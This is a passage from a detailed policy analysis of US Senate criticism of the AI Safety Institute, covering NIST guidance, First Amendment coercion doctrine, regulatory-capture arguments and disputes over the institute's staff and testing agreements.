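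Cruz did not show that anyone abroad directed or paid for the American work. He cited the Centre's British address, its mostly foreign directors and its joint research with the UK AI Safety Institute, but a group can do joint research without taking instructions from its partner. He also called the Centre a "principal of a foreign agent", which confuses the roles. A British organization can itself be a foreign principal, and whoever represents it in the United States would then have to register. Cruz could have built a case on the Centre's small American branch, but he dismissed it as "merely a shell subsidiary". His stronger argument was that FARA's exemption for academic work would not protect a group that also engages in politics.

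The letter became public on December 2. In a statement carried by Reuters in Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*, the Centre called itself "a strictly independent organisation" and promised to cooperate with the authorities if required. Cruz had asked the Justice Department for its records by December 12. The department did not immediately say whether it would reply, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Garland left office the next month, and there is no public sign that the department acted against the Centre. Lance Gooden, a Republican congressman from Texas, made a similar request in July 2026, asking the department to look into AI advocacy groups with undisclosed foreign links, including money from hostile governments (letter published by Rep. Gooden's office, 2026).

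Cruz also wrongly called the UK AI Safety Institute Britain's "AI regulator". In the institute's founding paper, which Cruz cited, the British government wrote that "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." Companies shared information with it voluntarily, and it was not responsible for deciding whether a model could be released. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up, so it was not a creation of the left either.

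The paper gives Cruz some support on speech. The institute's early tests were likely to examine whether a model could help someone run a "large-scale disinformation campaign", and to look for "biased outputs" and effects on democracy. The government intended the results to inform later regulation, although testing for these things does not ban them. The institute's first published results, described in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, instead covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own.

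### The Future of Privacy Forum letter

Cruz raised AISI again on April 7, 2025, by then as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, in a letter to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit that works on data privacy and AI policy. He had a local reason to be interested in the Forum. In the committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he called it a key player behind a Texas bill that would have made AI developers liable for discrimination by their systems.

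Cruz made his most direct accusation against the institute in his letter to the Forum, which had joined AISI's consortium (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He wrote that the consortium's real purpose was to give the administration a system of rules it could use for "policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters". He asked the Forum for all its documents and communications about AISI since February 8, 2024, the day the Commerce Department announced the consortium.

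Cruz's documents show that the Forum was a member of AISI's consortium and had received federal grants to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI". After Trump ordered agencies to end equity-related grants, the Forum removed the mention of Biden's order from the title of an old press release, and removed references to equity. Cruz linked to an archived copy of the original. He said the Forum was hiding its past support for the order, which is a reasonable explanation of the change. But the change doesn't show why AISI had a consortium.

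Cruz had little evidence of what the consortium's organizers wanted. He wrote that the consortium "tasked members with promoting AI 'fairness'", but cited the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published a year before the consortium began. He supported his claim about policing speech with a footnote on the Generative AI Profile, quoting NIST's concern about "offensive or hateful language" and "stereotypical content". The footnote also described a study, cited by NIST, on how automatic photo labels can erase social groups. In one of the study's examples, the label for a picture of marching suffragettes left out the injustice they were protesting. Cruz thus had proof that NIST regarded some lawful expression as a risk to manage, but no minutes, emails or testimony about the organizers' aims.

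In the same footnote, Cruz described two ways voluntary guidance could become binding, neither of which he had mentioned to Garland. In September 2024, the White House budget office had required federal agencies to follow NIST's framework when buying AI. The Trump administration later rescinded that requirement. State legislators had also written NIST's guidance into what he called "state AI laws" in Virginia, Texas and Colorado. Only Colorado's was law. The Texas measure was still a bill, and Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed his state's bill two weeks before Cruz wrote. Any government could make NIST's guidance binding in these ways without involving AISI's consortium.

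## Could the government's AI guidance have restricted speech?

Cruz's case rested mainly on two documents, the Generative AI Profile and AISI's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The Profile's advice to companies covers a good deal of lawful speech, while AISI's draft is mostly about weapons, hacking and sexual abuse images. NIST could not enforce either document, so the danger to speech depended on whether someone else could enforce them.

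### What NIST advised in the Generative AI Profile

The Profile supplements NIST's 2023 framework and shares its main title. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency named 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation: false statements that a model presents with confidence, often called hallucinations.
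- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement and advice on self-harm, along with hateful or stereotyping material.
- Data privacy: leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it.
- Environmental impacts: the energy used to train and run models.
- Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output.
- Human-AI configuration: users' excessive trust in a system or emotional attachment to it.
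- Information integrity: cheap production of false or misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns.
- Information security: AI-assisted hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
- Intellectual property: copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content: child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults made without their consent.
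- Value chain and component integration: data and software from outside suppliers that nobody has properly checked.

The speech dispute is mainly about hateful content, bias and information integrity. NIST put threats and incitement, which the government may punish, in the same category as hateful language, which it generally may not. Cruz's staff made the legal argument in their 2025 report for the Senate Commerce Committee, citing two Supreme Court cases. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) rejected a general First Amendment exception for false statements, and *Matal v. Tam* (2017) held that the government may not suppress ideas because they offend.

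NIST followed the list with about 200 suggested actions. It advised companies to "analyze [generative AI] output for harmful content, potential misinformation" and other material. It recommended standard tests to "quantify systemic bias, stereotyping, denigration, and hateful content" in a model's answers, and suggested that companies have people label denigrating content in a sample of real use. To reduce bias, it suggested that developers could change the mix of training data, reorder a model's candidate outputs, or train the model on inputs designed to make it fail.

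Critics' strongest example would be NIST's advice to install filters against "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Courts can decide what is illegal, but NIST did not define "inappropriate" or "false" and left both to the developer. NIST also advised organizations to plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and it listed information integrity among the risks that might justify a halt. A company that followed both pieces of advice could withhold a model because of its answers about disputed facts.

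NIST did not name any political claim or viewpoint that a model should avoid. Much of its advice on information integrity is about provenance, or records such as watermarks and digital signatures that show where a picture or text came from. Its example of harm was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly pushed down the stock market. NIST also let each organization decide how much risk to accept, and warned developers to allow for error when measuring something as complex as hateful content.

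The Profile lists NIST's AI Innovation Lab, part of its Information Technology Laboratory, as the contact, and the lab drew on a public working group. Cruz's staff wrote that NIST had published the Profile under Biden's order and "guidance from its AI Safety Institute". Their footnote cites the November 2023 press release announcing that the Commerce Department would set up AISI, but the release contains no such guidance. AISI's chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was among the contributors to the Profile whom NIST thanked, so critics had some reason to treat the Profile and AISI as parts of one program. However, the passages they quoted came from another part of NIST.

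### What AISI advised on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) released its own guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), as a draft for public comment on the same day as the Profile. The draft, numbered NIST AI 800-1, deals with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. AISI listed cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, intimate images of real people made without their consent, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The draft "does not address" bias, discrimination or hallucination, and refers readers to the Profile for those.

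AISI's list includes "deception and obfuscation", wording that follows Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, where it describes a model that evades human control. The phrase sounds more like a concern about false speech than the other items on the list do.

AISI asked developers to list, before building a model, who might misuse it, for what task, and with which of its capabilities. They would then estimate how much the model would help such a person compared with tools already available, and decide what level of risk they would not accept. AISI also asked them to protect the model from theft, test it, add safeguards before release, watch for misuse afterward, and disclose how they had managed the risk. To guard against biological weapons, for example, a developer might test whether the model helps a non-expert with a difficult laboratory step and, if so, train it to refuse.

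In January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with new appendices applying the method to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. AISI now called the guidelines "voluntary" in the opening sentence and dropped the phrase about deception. It also removed the explicit exclusion of bias, stating only that the draft did not cover every important risk. AISI's detailed examples give no sign that it meant to use this change, or the new reference to "harmful or dangerous content, such as" sexual abuse images, to restrict political speech, though a suspicious reader could think either one left room for that.

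AISI's approach could still affect lawful speech. NIST acknowledged in the Profile that much information relevant to biological and chemical threats is already public. A model trained to refuse questions about this information may also refuse to answer a student or a vaccine researcher. That is a real drawback, but it differs from the control over political speech that Cruz feared.

In his November 2024 letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that AISI's draft was "expected to act as a regulatory framework" for companies designing models. He did not say who expected this. The draft was still unfinished when Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* was open for comment until March 15, 2025.

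### How voluntary guidance can become binding

In July 2024, according to MeriTalk, Cruz objected that Biden had told NIST to guide other agencies and private industry in developing "standards by which to regulate AI". Other public bodies can make NIST's advice mandatory, and they have done so before.

Federal purchasing is the best-tested way to make voluntary guidance binding. The Pentagon requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's cybersecurity controls, which NIST publishes as recommendations. A contractor that falsely claims to comply may face a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover triple damages. Cruz's staff cited this law in a footnote to their 2025 report. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in contracts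 with the Pentagon and NASA.

Biden's budget office had begun taking the same approach in its 2024 rules for buying AI. Purchasing rules can also apply directly to a model's answers. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A company that refuses such terms loses the sale. It can instead build a separate version for the government, although a single version for all customers may be cheaper.

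Another agency can adopt NIST's guidance under its own powers. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary advice for owners of critical infrastructure, and in 2017 Trump ordered every federal agency to use it. In his executive order on AI, Biden went further and planned to make AI guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory, which could have bound private companies. Officials had 240 days after the guidelines were finished to start making them mandatory, according to a chart of the order's deadlines by the law firm Brownstein. The Department of Homeland Security published its guidelines in April 2024, but Trump revoked the order before any agency had made them mandatory. In most cases, a mandate would have required a public rulemaking that companies could challenge in court.

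States can reward companies for following NIST's guidance. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. It offered a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's AI framework. Those provisions had little to do with chatbots' answers about politics.

In June 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed an AI law passed by the state's Republican legislature. A company accused of violating it has a defense if it discovers the problem through its own review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Seven months before the signing, Cruz had counted the Profile among the Biden administration's "censorship-enabling" restrictions. The Texas law doesn't require companies to use the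 Profile, but it gives NIST's staff some influence over state law because they can change the document without a vote by the Texas legislature or Congress.

Someone suing a company for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care, and can offer a government agency's guidance as evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Shames-Yeakel v. Citizens Financial Bank* (2009), a thief had used online banking to take $26,500 from a couple's credit line. A federal judge in Illinois allowed the couple's negligence claim against the bank to proceed, citing guidance from federal banking regulators that a password alone gave too little protection for high-risk transactions.

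A similar argument could apply to AI. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because he had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care. A future plaintiff could cite NIST's advice on filtering false content as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The First Amendment allows lawsuits over many defamatory statements, but a company worried about being sued might also suppress answers that are true or merely disputed.

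Officials can pressure companies informally without a guidance document, though they can use one to make a demand look reasonable. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records on how the companies had trained their models, and suggested that they might have broken the state's consumer protection law. Unlike AISI, Bailey could investigate and sue the companies. Missouri had previously sued the Biden administration over its pressure on social media companies.

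### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Under the First Amendment, officials may criticize speech and ask a company to change it, but they may not use threats to make the company suppress speech. The Supreme Court has drawn this line largely in cases where officials never issued a formal ban.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) is the case closest to AISI's situation, because it involved a public body with no power to punish anyone. Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from harmful reading. The commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to the police, and officers visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held 8–1 that Rhode Island was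 running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, because distributors had good reason to see the notices as threats even though the commission could not punish them itself.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the official, Maria Vullo, had a great deal of formal power because she ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she publicly urged those companies to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to go easy on violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The justices had not yet heard evidence on whether the allegations were true.

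Lower courts had been using four considerations to separate persuasion from coercion, and the Court found them helpful in *Vullo*:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

None of them settles a case alone.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, was a suit by Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals to stop federal officials from pressing social media platforms to remove posts. A federal appeals court had found that some officials had probably coerced the platforms or "significantly encouraged" them to act. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal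 stake needed to sue. They had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them further harm, because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and had removed similar posts before the pressure began.

The Court also did not decide how much encouragement, without a threat, makes the government responsible for a company's decision. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, would have let one plaintiff sue and thought the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

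### A recommendation before release

Suppose AISI tests a new model under one of its voluntary agreements. The model generates an answer that COVID-19 probably escaped from a laboratory, and AISI recommends that the developer make the answer less certain before release.

If AISI only writes this in a technical report, a court would probably treat it as persuasion, because AISI had no power to delay the model and the report mentions no penalty. A court might rule differently if an official added that the Commerce Department would remember the company's response. AISI belonged to that department, which controls exports of advanced chips and in September 2024 proposed rules requiring reports on the largest AI models. The official would be linking a request about speech to the government's power over the company, as Vullo allegedly did. After *Bantam Books*, AISI could not defend itself just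 by saying that its guidance was voluntary.

Many cases would fall between these two. An official might call several times, or ask why the company had not made the change, without mentioning any consequence. A court would have to consider how the company understood the calls and whether it had rejected other recommendations without being penalized. *Murthy* offers little guidance because the Court never reached the question of encouragement.

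Bringing the case to court would be hard. The developer could sue, but might prefer to stay on good terms with the department. A user who wanted the original answer would have to show that AISI had caused the change, and might never learn what AISI had recommended. Developers also alter their models' answers for many reasons of their own. In February 2024, five months before NIST published the final Profile, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's images of people after its attempt to show a diverse range of them produced Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

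Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. If other courts agreed, developers would find it harder to challenge government pressure over their models' answers.

### The search for an actual case

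No public record shows AISI asking a developer to remove or change lawful speech. AISI and the UK AI Safety Institute released joint test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and also tested how well Claude's safeguards resisted attempts to get around them. They reported no tests of political opinions or misinformation.

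Cruz's staff did not identify such a request in their 2025 report either. They argued that the Profile "was not merely guidance" because NIST had also started a testing program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which they said would check models for offensive content and other speech harms. In ARIA's pilot, testers tried applications that planned meals, offered travel advice and discussed television series without giving away the plot. The pilot offers no example of officials suppressing an opinion, although later rounds could have covered more sensitive subjects because NIST designed ARIA to study AI's effects on society.

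This absence of evidence counts in AISI's favor, but evidence had fewer than five months to accumulate between AISI's first testing agreements and the end of Biden's term, and most of what AISI told companies was private. The public learned the details of CISA's dealings with social media companies largely through lawsuits and congressional investigations, some of them years later.

Critics have a stronger case about how the guidance might later have been used. NIST's staff can publish advice on false or hateful content without a vote of Congress, and a purchasing office, a state legislature or a judge can then give it legal force. Supporters of AISI can reply that each of those bodies has its own legal authority and is accountable for how it uses it. AISI's own guidance also contained little about political speech for them to adopt. The point about accountability is weaker for private pressure,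 where there may be no public decision to challenge.

Congress could address much of this by limiting the office's powers. Cruz's staff recommended "guardrails" to keep CAISI and other federal AI programs from restricting speech in the name of preventing harm. Trump has since set a narrower limit in an executive order on voluntary security tests for advanced models. According to GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*, officials may not use the tests to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. A similar clause in a law establishing the institute would have kept officials from turning tests directly into a government approval process for models. To protect speech as well, Congress would have had to restrict what changes officials could request from companies and require officials to disclose those requests.

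## Would the institute have protected large AI companies from competition?

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with it. Cruz and Winfree accused the leading AI companies of supporting AISI for this reason. The companies did ask Congress to make the institute permanent. But AISI had no power to impose costs on anyone, and the claim about competition depends on such a power.

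### Cruz's account of regulatory capture

Cruz made the argument on July 31, 2024, in his opening statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, which was considering the AISI bill and several other bills on AI. He described a sequence of events:

1. Wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies "hype up" their products as uniquely powerful and dangerous, and ask the government to save them from themselves.
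2. The companies place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write frameworks and bills on using AI responsibly.
3. The companies applaud when the government creates a new bureaucracy.
4. Broad regulation then protects the established companies from competition, enriches consultants and contractors, and drives innovation to China.

Cruz called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture", in which firms use a public agency to serve their own interests. He wanted "incremental and targeted" laws instead. He dismissed AI's existential dangers as "all theoretical", but named cybersecurity as a risk that Congress could guard against now. AISI had published draft guidance covering AI-assisted cyberattacks days earlier.

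Ted Cruz made a historical case in a 2024 op-ed, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", written with Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas. According to Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, the op-ed opened by praising President Clinton's "hands-off approach" to the early internet and crediting it with extraordinary growth. Kraus, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for the institute, replied that Clinton's policy was not always hands-off, citing among other examples the Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft. That example is awkward for an argument about competition, because the government was restraining a dominant company.

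Cruz also blamed regulation for Europe's shortage of large technology companies. Kraus answered that most of the major European rules came after the American companies had become dominant. He did cite one finding that supports Cruz's argument. In a 2025 survey commissioned by a trade association, 59% of small European technology businesses developing AI said that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of American developers.

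Cruz knew that AISI's supporters would call its guidance voluntary. At the July hearing on AI and privacy, he referred to "supposedly-optional" guidance written by officials, some of whom had recently worked for the companies they wanted to regulate (Senate Commerce Committee). He did not explain at that hearing how optional guidance would burden a small firm. He came closer to an explanation at a 2025 hearing, where he said that Biden's order had laid the groundwork for audits and certifications and had "inspired similar efforts in state legislatures" (IAPP, *A view from DC*), so on his account the costs would come from state laws.

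In September 2025 Cruz warned of regulation that "only Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists, can navigate", in an article republished in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI's Future be American?*. He was promoting his SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for waivers of up to 10 years from federal rules. Kraus explains that agencies would consider each applicant's plans for reducing foreseeable risks. Large companies with many lawyers would probably also find those applications easier to write.

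### Winfree and the start-up investors

Winfree, who also raised legal and funding objections, responded in October 2024 to an industry letter supporting AISI. He called the companies' campaign "classic regulatory capture" and wrote that "tech giants are maneuvering to choose their own regulators" (Winfree). He claimed that they had asked Congress to empower AISI to regulate their industry, but the signers had asked for a law and money to support research and the testing of AI systems before release, not for AISI to have any power over companies.

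The venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made a broader version of the argument on behalf of start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, they wrote that successful companies try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by obtaining rules that new firms cannot satisfy. They did not mention AISI or NIST. Their complaint about AI was that regulators were getting approval to hobble it with investigations, prosecutions and threats, but AISI could not investigate or prosecute anyone.

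Andreessen and Horowitz had a financial interest in the outcome because their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, profits when the start-ups it invests in grow. *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, published in Tech Policy Press, argued that effective consumer protection might hurt the firm's investments. Although the firm championed small companies, it had also joined a $6 billion investment in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in May 2024.

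By November the two investors had agreed with Microsoft, a supporter of AISI, on some principles for regulating AI. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by the leaders of both firms, called for a "science and standards-based approach" to AI law and urged lawmakers to adopt a regulation only if its benefits outweighed its costs, including the cost of bureaucracy to start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz later proposed a federal office to study AI's security capabilities, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Such an office could do much of what AISI did, so the firm evidently did not fear the capture of every federal body that studies AI.

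### How a fixed cost favors large firms

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A few companies can each gain a great deal from a favorable rule, so they have good reason to organize and lobby for it. The public may lose more in total, but each person loses too little to make opposing the rule worthwhile.

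Stigler thought that established firms especially wanted control over the entry of new rivals. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since Congress created it in 1938. The board could keep new airlines out because they needed its permission to fly between states.

A regulator can also discourage new firms without refusing permission to anyone, if compliance costs every firm about the same amount. Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on testing. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on testing, while one with $20 million would spend 10%, which could be more than its profit. The large company might support the law despite the cost, because it could win customers from smaller competitors that raise their prices or close.

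Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting smaller developers. Biden's reporting duty covered only models trained with very large amounts of computing. A 2024 California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, used the same main threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a training cost of more than $100 million. In the invented example, the $2 million test would add at most 2% to the cost of training such a model, and the firm with $20 million in revenue could not train one without outside investors. However, an exemption based only on computing would cover fewer firms over time, because more of them would cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

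Cruz accepted fixed costs of this kind when he thought the harm was serious enough. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote the Take It Down Act, which was enacted in 2025. It requires online platforms, including small ones, to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent when the subject asks.

The AISI bill imposed no such cost, because a developer could have turned down AISI's tests and ignored its guidance without paying anything. Cruz's argument better fits another bill before the committee that day, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, whose lead sponsor was a Republican, John Thune of South Dakota. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, that bill would have required companies using "critical-impact" AI to carry out detailed risk assessments. Cruz was criticizing the day's AI bills as a group, and his warning about "overly broad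 AI regulation" applies much more to a compulsory assessment than to a voluntary test.

### Who asked Congress for the institute

Large companies openly supported the AISI bill. Two days before Cruz spoke, the bill's sponsors publicized the companies' support in a Senate Commerce Committee announcement, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. It accompanied a letter to the leaders of the Senate and House committees responsible for NIST. A second letter, to the leaders of both chambers, followed on October 21, and this was the one Winfree attacked.

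The two lists of signers overlap heavily. The table gives the totals and examples from each group.

| Signers | July 29, 2024 | October 21, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 49 | 66 |
| Large AI developers | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Smaller AI companies | Clarifai, Cohere, Leela AI, TrueLaw | Clarifai, Cohere, Leela AI |
| Universities and their research centers | Carnegie Mellon, Drexel, centers at Berkeley and Duquesne | Carnegie Mellon, Drexel, a center at Berkeley |
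| Open-source and open-data organizations | Common Crawl Foundation, EleutherAI, Free Software Foundation | Common Crawl Foundation, EleutherAI, Hugging Face |
| Venture investors | A.Capital, SV Angel | A.Capital, SV Angel |

Several of these signers stood to lose a lot if AISI had protected the largest developers. Cohere, a Canadian start-up, competes with OpenAI in selling language models. EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains models and gives them away, and Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing them. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that has long called for stronger antitrust rules for technology platforms, signed both letters.

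But the variety of signatories does not show who did the lobbying or whose views would matter once AISI began writing guidance. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represents many of the largest technology companies, appeared at or near the top of both lists. A university that signed could not send as many people to NIST meetings as Microsoft could. Most small AI companies signed neither letter, though that does not mean they opposed the bill.

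The lists also lend some support to Cruz's remark about consultants. BABL AI, which signed in July, audits AI systems. Trustible, which signed both letters, sells software that helps companies manage AI risks and comply with rules. The consulting firm Accenture joined in October. All three could expect more business if more companies followed government guidance, even voluntarily.

The signers of the July letter argued instead that AISI mattered most to businesses outside the technology industry, which lacked the means to design their own tests of AI systems. The National Retail Federation, whose members mostly buy AI from others, signed both letters. Buyers want reliable information about products and would generally be worse off with fewer sellers.

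Industry support for the institute is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Companies may back an agency to shut out rivals, but they may also want a common test that customers trust, or hope that a voluntary program will persuade Congress not to pass stricter rules. The last motive is also self-interested, but avoiding stricter rules would leave small firms with fewer legal duties.

### The dispute over AISI's staff

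Paul Christiano, AISI's head of AI safety, was an obvious example for Cruz's claim about former employees. He had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models follow human intentions, according to NIST (2024). There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started the project that became METR, an independent group that tests frontier models.

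Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021, more than three years before he joined AISI. That makes it hard to argue that OpenAI "placed" him there, as Cruz said companies did systematically. His tie to Anthropic was more recent. He was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024, when he stepped down to take the government job, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body meant to help the company balance its stockholders' interests against its public purpose. Anthropic designed it to choose some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them.

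Federal ethics rules limit what someone with such ties may do. A criminal law, section 208 of title 18, bars federal employees from working on a particular matter that affects their finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. A separate regulation applies when a party to a matter is an organization where the employee worked or served as a trustee in the past year. If a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality, the employee should stay out of the matter unless the agency gives permission.

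OpenAI fell outside that one-year period, but Anthropic was a closer case. AISI announced its testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, four months after Christiano left the trust. Government lawyers could have argued that he had served the trust, not the company. If they treated the two as one, he would have needed to step aside from the Anthropic agreement or get permission to work on it. Agencies do not routinely publish these decisions, so outsiders cannot easily check what NIST decided.

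The one-year rule also has a gap relevant to the capture argument, because it generally does not cover guidance for a whole industry. It applies to matters involving specific parties, such as a contract or an agreement with a named company. Christiano could therefore have recused himself from testing Anthropic's models and still advised every developer on how to test its own.

Winfree objected mainly to Christiano's beliefs. He quoted Christiano's estimate of a "10 to 20% chance of AI takeover" in which most humans die, and called such thinking apocalyptic. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophe, would compromise the institute's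 objectivity. The report relied on two anonymous sources. In the same article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on the biological, chemical and nuclear risks that Biden had told NIST to study.

These complaints do not fit easily with the idea that Christiano was serving his former employers. Someone who thinks AI may kill most people has his own reasons to want developers to slow down. But sincere officials can still be captured. The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists, who opposed alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, both supported laws closing liquor stores on Sundays. AI companies could likewise profit from rules that researchers proposed out of real concern. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk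 of human extinction from AI a global priority. Many academics with no AI company to protect also signed it, which counts against Cruz's suggestion that the warnings were a commercial invention.

Winfree also criticized AISI for hiring "cultural anthropologists" with little experience of technology. He did not name anyone. AISI's chief vision officer, Adam Russell, had a doctorate in anthropology, but he had also managed research programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and led an AI division at the University of Southern California.

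Members of both parties on the House Science Committee made a better-documented complaint about outside influence in December 2023, when they criticized NIST for planning research grants related to AISI without announcing an open competition. VentureBeat reported that the concern centered on a possible grant to RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the same Anthropic trust as Christiano. Matheny left the trust that month to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to the LessWrong post. Overlaps like this show how small the field was and how much AISI depended on people who already knew the companies. An open competition for grants would have reduced that problem without closing the institute.

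### What large companies could gain from voluntary tests

AISI, later renamed CAISI, signed testing agreements only with large or very well-funded developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. By then the center had renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Supporters can explain the choice of companies by the purpose of the tests, which was to find dangerous abilities. These were likely to appear first in the most capable models, which few companies could afford to build.

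The agreements might still have given these companies an advantage. OpenAI could tell a bank or hospital that government experts had examined its model, which a start-up without an agreement could not do. AISI had about $10 million a year, too little to test every developer that wanted the same endorsement. If customers had come to expect a government test, it could have become a barrier to small firms even though it was voluntary. Cruz and Winfree did not name a customer that had asked for such a test. AISI could also have reduced the risk by publishing its tests for others to run.

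AISI also needed the companies' consent to see their unreleased models, which gave it a reason to keep them satisfied. Winfree's phrase about companies choosing their own regulators fits this problem well. The likely result, though, would be lenient tests or softened reports, which would give the public false confidence in the largest companies' models but would not stop a smaller company from selling its own.

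A public testing office can also make competition easier. In July 2024 NIST released Dioptra, free software for testing how well AI models withstand attacks, and suggested that small and medium-sized businesses could use it. In the invented example, if free public tests reduced the cost of testing from $2 million to $200,000, the smaller company's testing costs would fall from 10% of revenue to 1%, while the saving would hardly matter to the larger company. The benefit would depend on whether the tests suited small firms' products, and a consortium in which the largest developers had the most staff and data might well design tests around those developers' models.

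The Biden administration's policy on open models also fits poorly with a plan to protect the leading companies. Many start-ups build products on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can adapt them. On July 30, 2024, the day before Cruz's statement, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of these models but not to restrict them at that time. Restrictions would have removed one of the main sources of low-cost competition for OpenAI and Anthropic.

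### A license would have been different

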